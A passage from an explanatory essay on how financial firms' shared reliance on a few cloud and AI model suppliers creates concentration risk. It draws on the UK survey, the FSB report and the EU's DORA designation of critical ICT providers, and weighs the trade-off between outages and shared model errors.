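Financial supervisors have more reason than most to worry about shared dependence, because one bank's trouble can spread to others. The best survey figures come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority questioned 118 financial firms in 2024. Outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named cloud providers received 73% of all mentions of cloud providers, and the three most-named model providers received 44% of mentions in their category. These shares reflect how often firms use the same suppliers, but not how badly a supplier's failure would hurt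 them.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined shared dependence in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). A case study in the report covers firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers, including how essential the service is, how many firms share the supplier, and how easily they could replace it. The FSB noted that global technology companies had come to control more of the AI supply chain, although competition in hardware had also grown.

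The main finding was that supervisors can measure little of this dependence. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that supervisors were still at an "early stage" and that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed dependence on outside suppliers among the hardest risks to track, because data are scarce and suppliers are not transparent. Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, described AI adoption as "not yet transformational" in slides from November and wrote that existing rules already address many of the weaknesses.

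The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how ESMA and the EU's two other financial supervisors used those registers to find the suppliers on which the sector depends most. Their criteria included how hard each supplier would be to replace.

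On 18 November 2025, a month after the AWS failure, EU supervisors published a list of 19 suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators and telecoms companies. The list also includes IBM, so it covers all four of the main platform companies. The supervisors can now inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and fine those that refuse to cooperate.

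Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. If a European insurer uses Claude through Amazon, the supervisors can examine how Amazon recovers from a database failure, but they have no direct power to ask Anthropic how it tests an update that could change thousands of claims decisions at once.

### Whether customers would do better alone

The insurer would not necessarily be safer running its own machines. A large provider has engineers on duty at all hours and spare capacity that a small firm could not afford. It can repair a security flaw once for everyone and notice an attack spread over many customers, as Anthropic did with the spying campaign in 2025. The AWS failure lasted less than 0.2% of the year.

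As an invented example, suppose 1,000 firms each run their own machines, which are down for 40 hours a year at random times. Together the firms lose 40,000 hours a year, but on average only four or five are down at once. If they all move to one cloud that is down for 15 hours a year, the total falls to 15,000 hours. Each firm has less downtime, but all 1,000 are now down at the same time.

Whether it is worth relying on one large provider depends on what the firms' customers can do during an outage. People can wait a day for a streaming service or a letter about a claim. They can use another card if one bank's payment system fails, but they can't easily pay for food if every bank's system is down. The case for relying on large providers is therefore convincing for most applications and much weaker for the few that serve as each other's backup.

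The argument also applies better to outages than to shared mistakes. Everyone notices an outage, and it ends when engineers fix the fault. If a model wrongly rejects the same kind of claim at every insurer, the error may go unnoticed for years, because each insurer sees only its own rejections and the model's overall accuracy looks good. More engineers at the provider won't find such errors unless somebody compares results across firms, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the hiring records. DORA's registers list which suppliers each firm uses, but not which claims or customers the suppliers' models got wrong.
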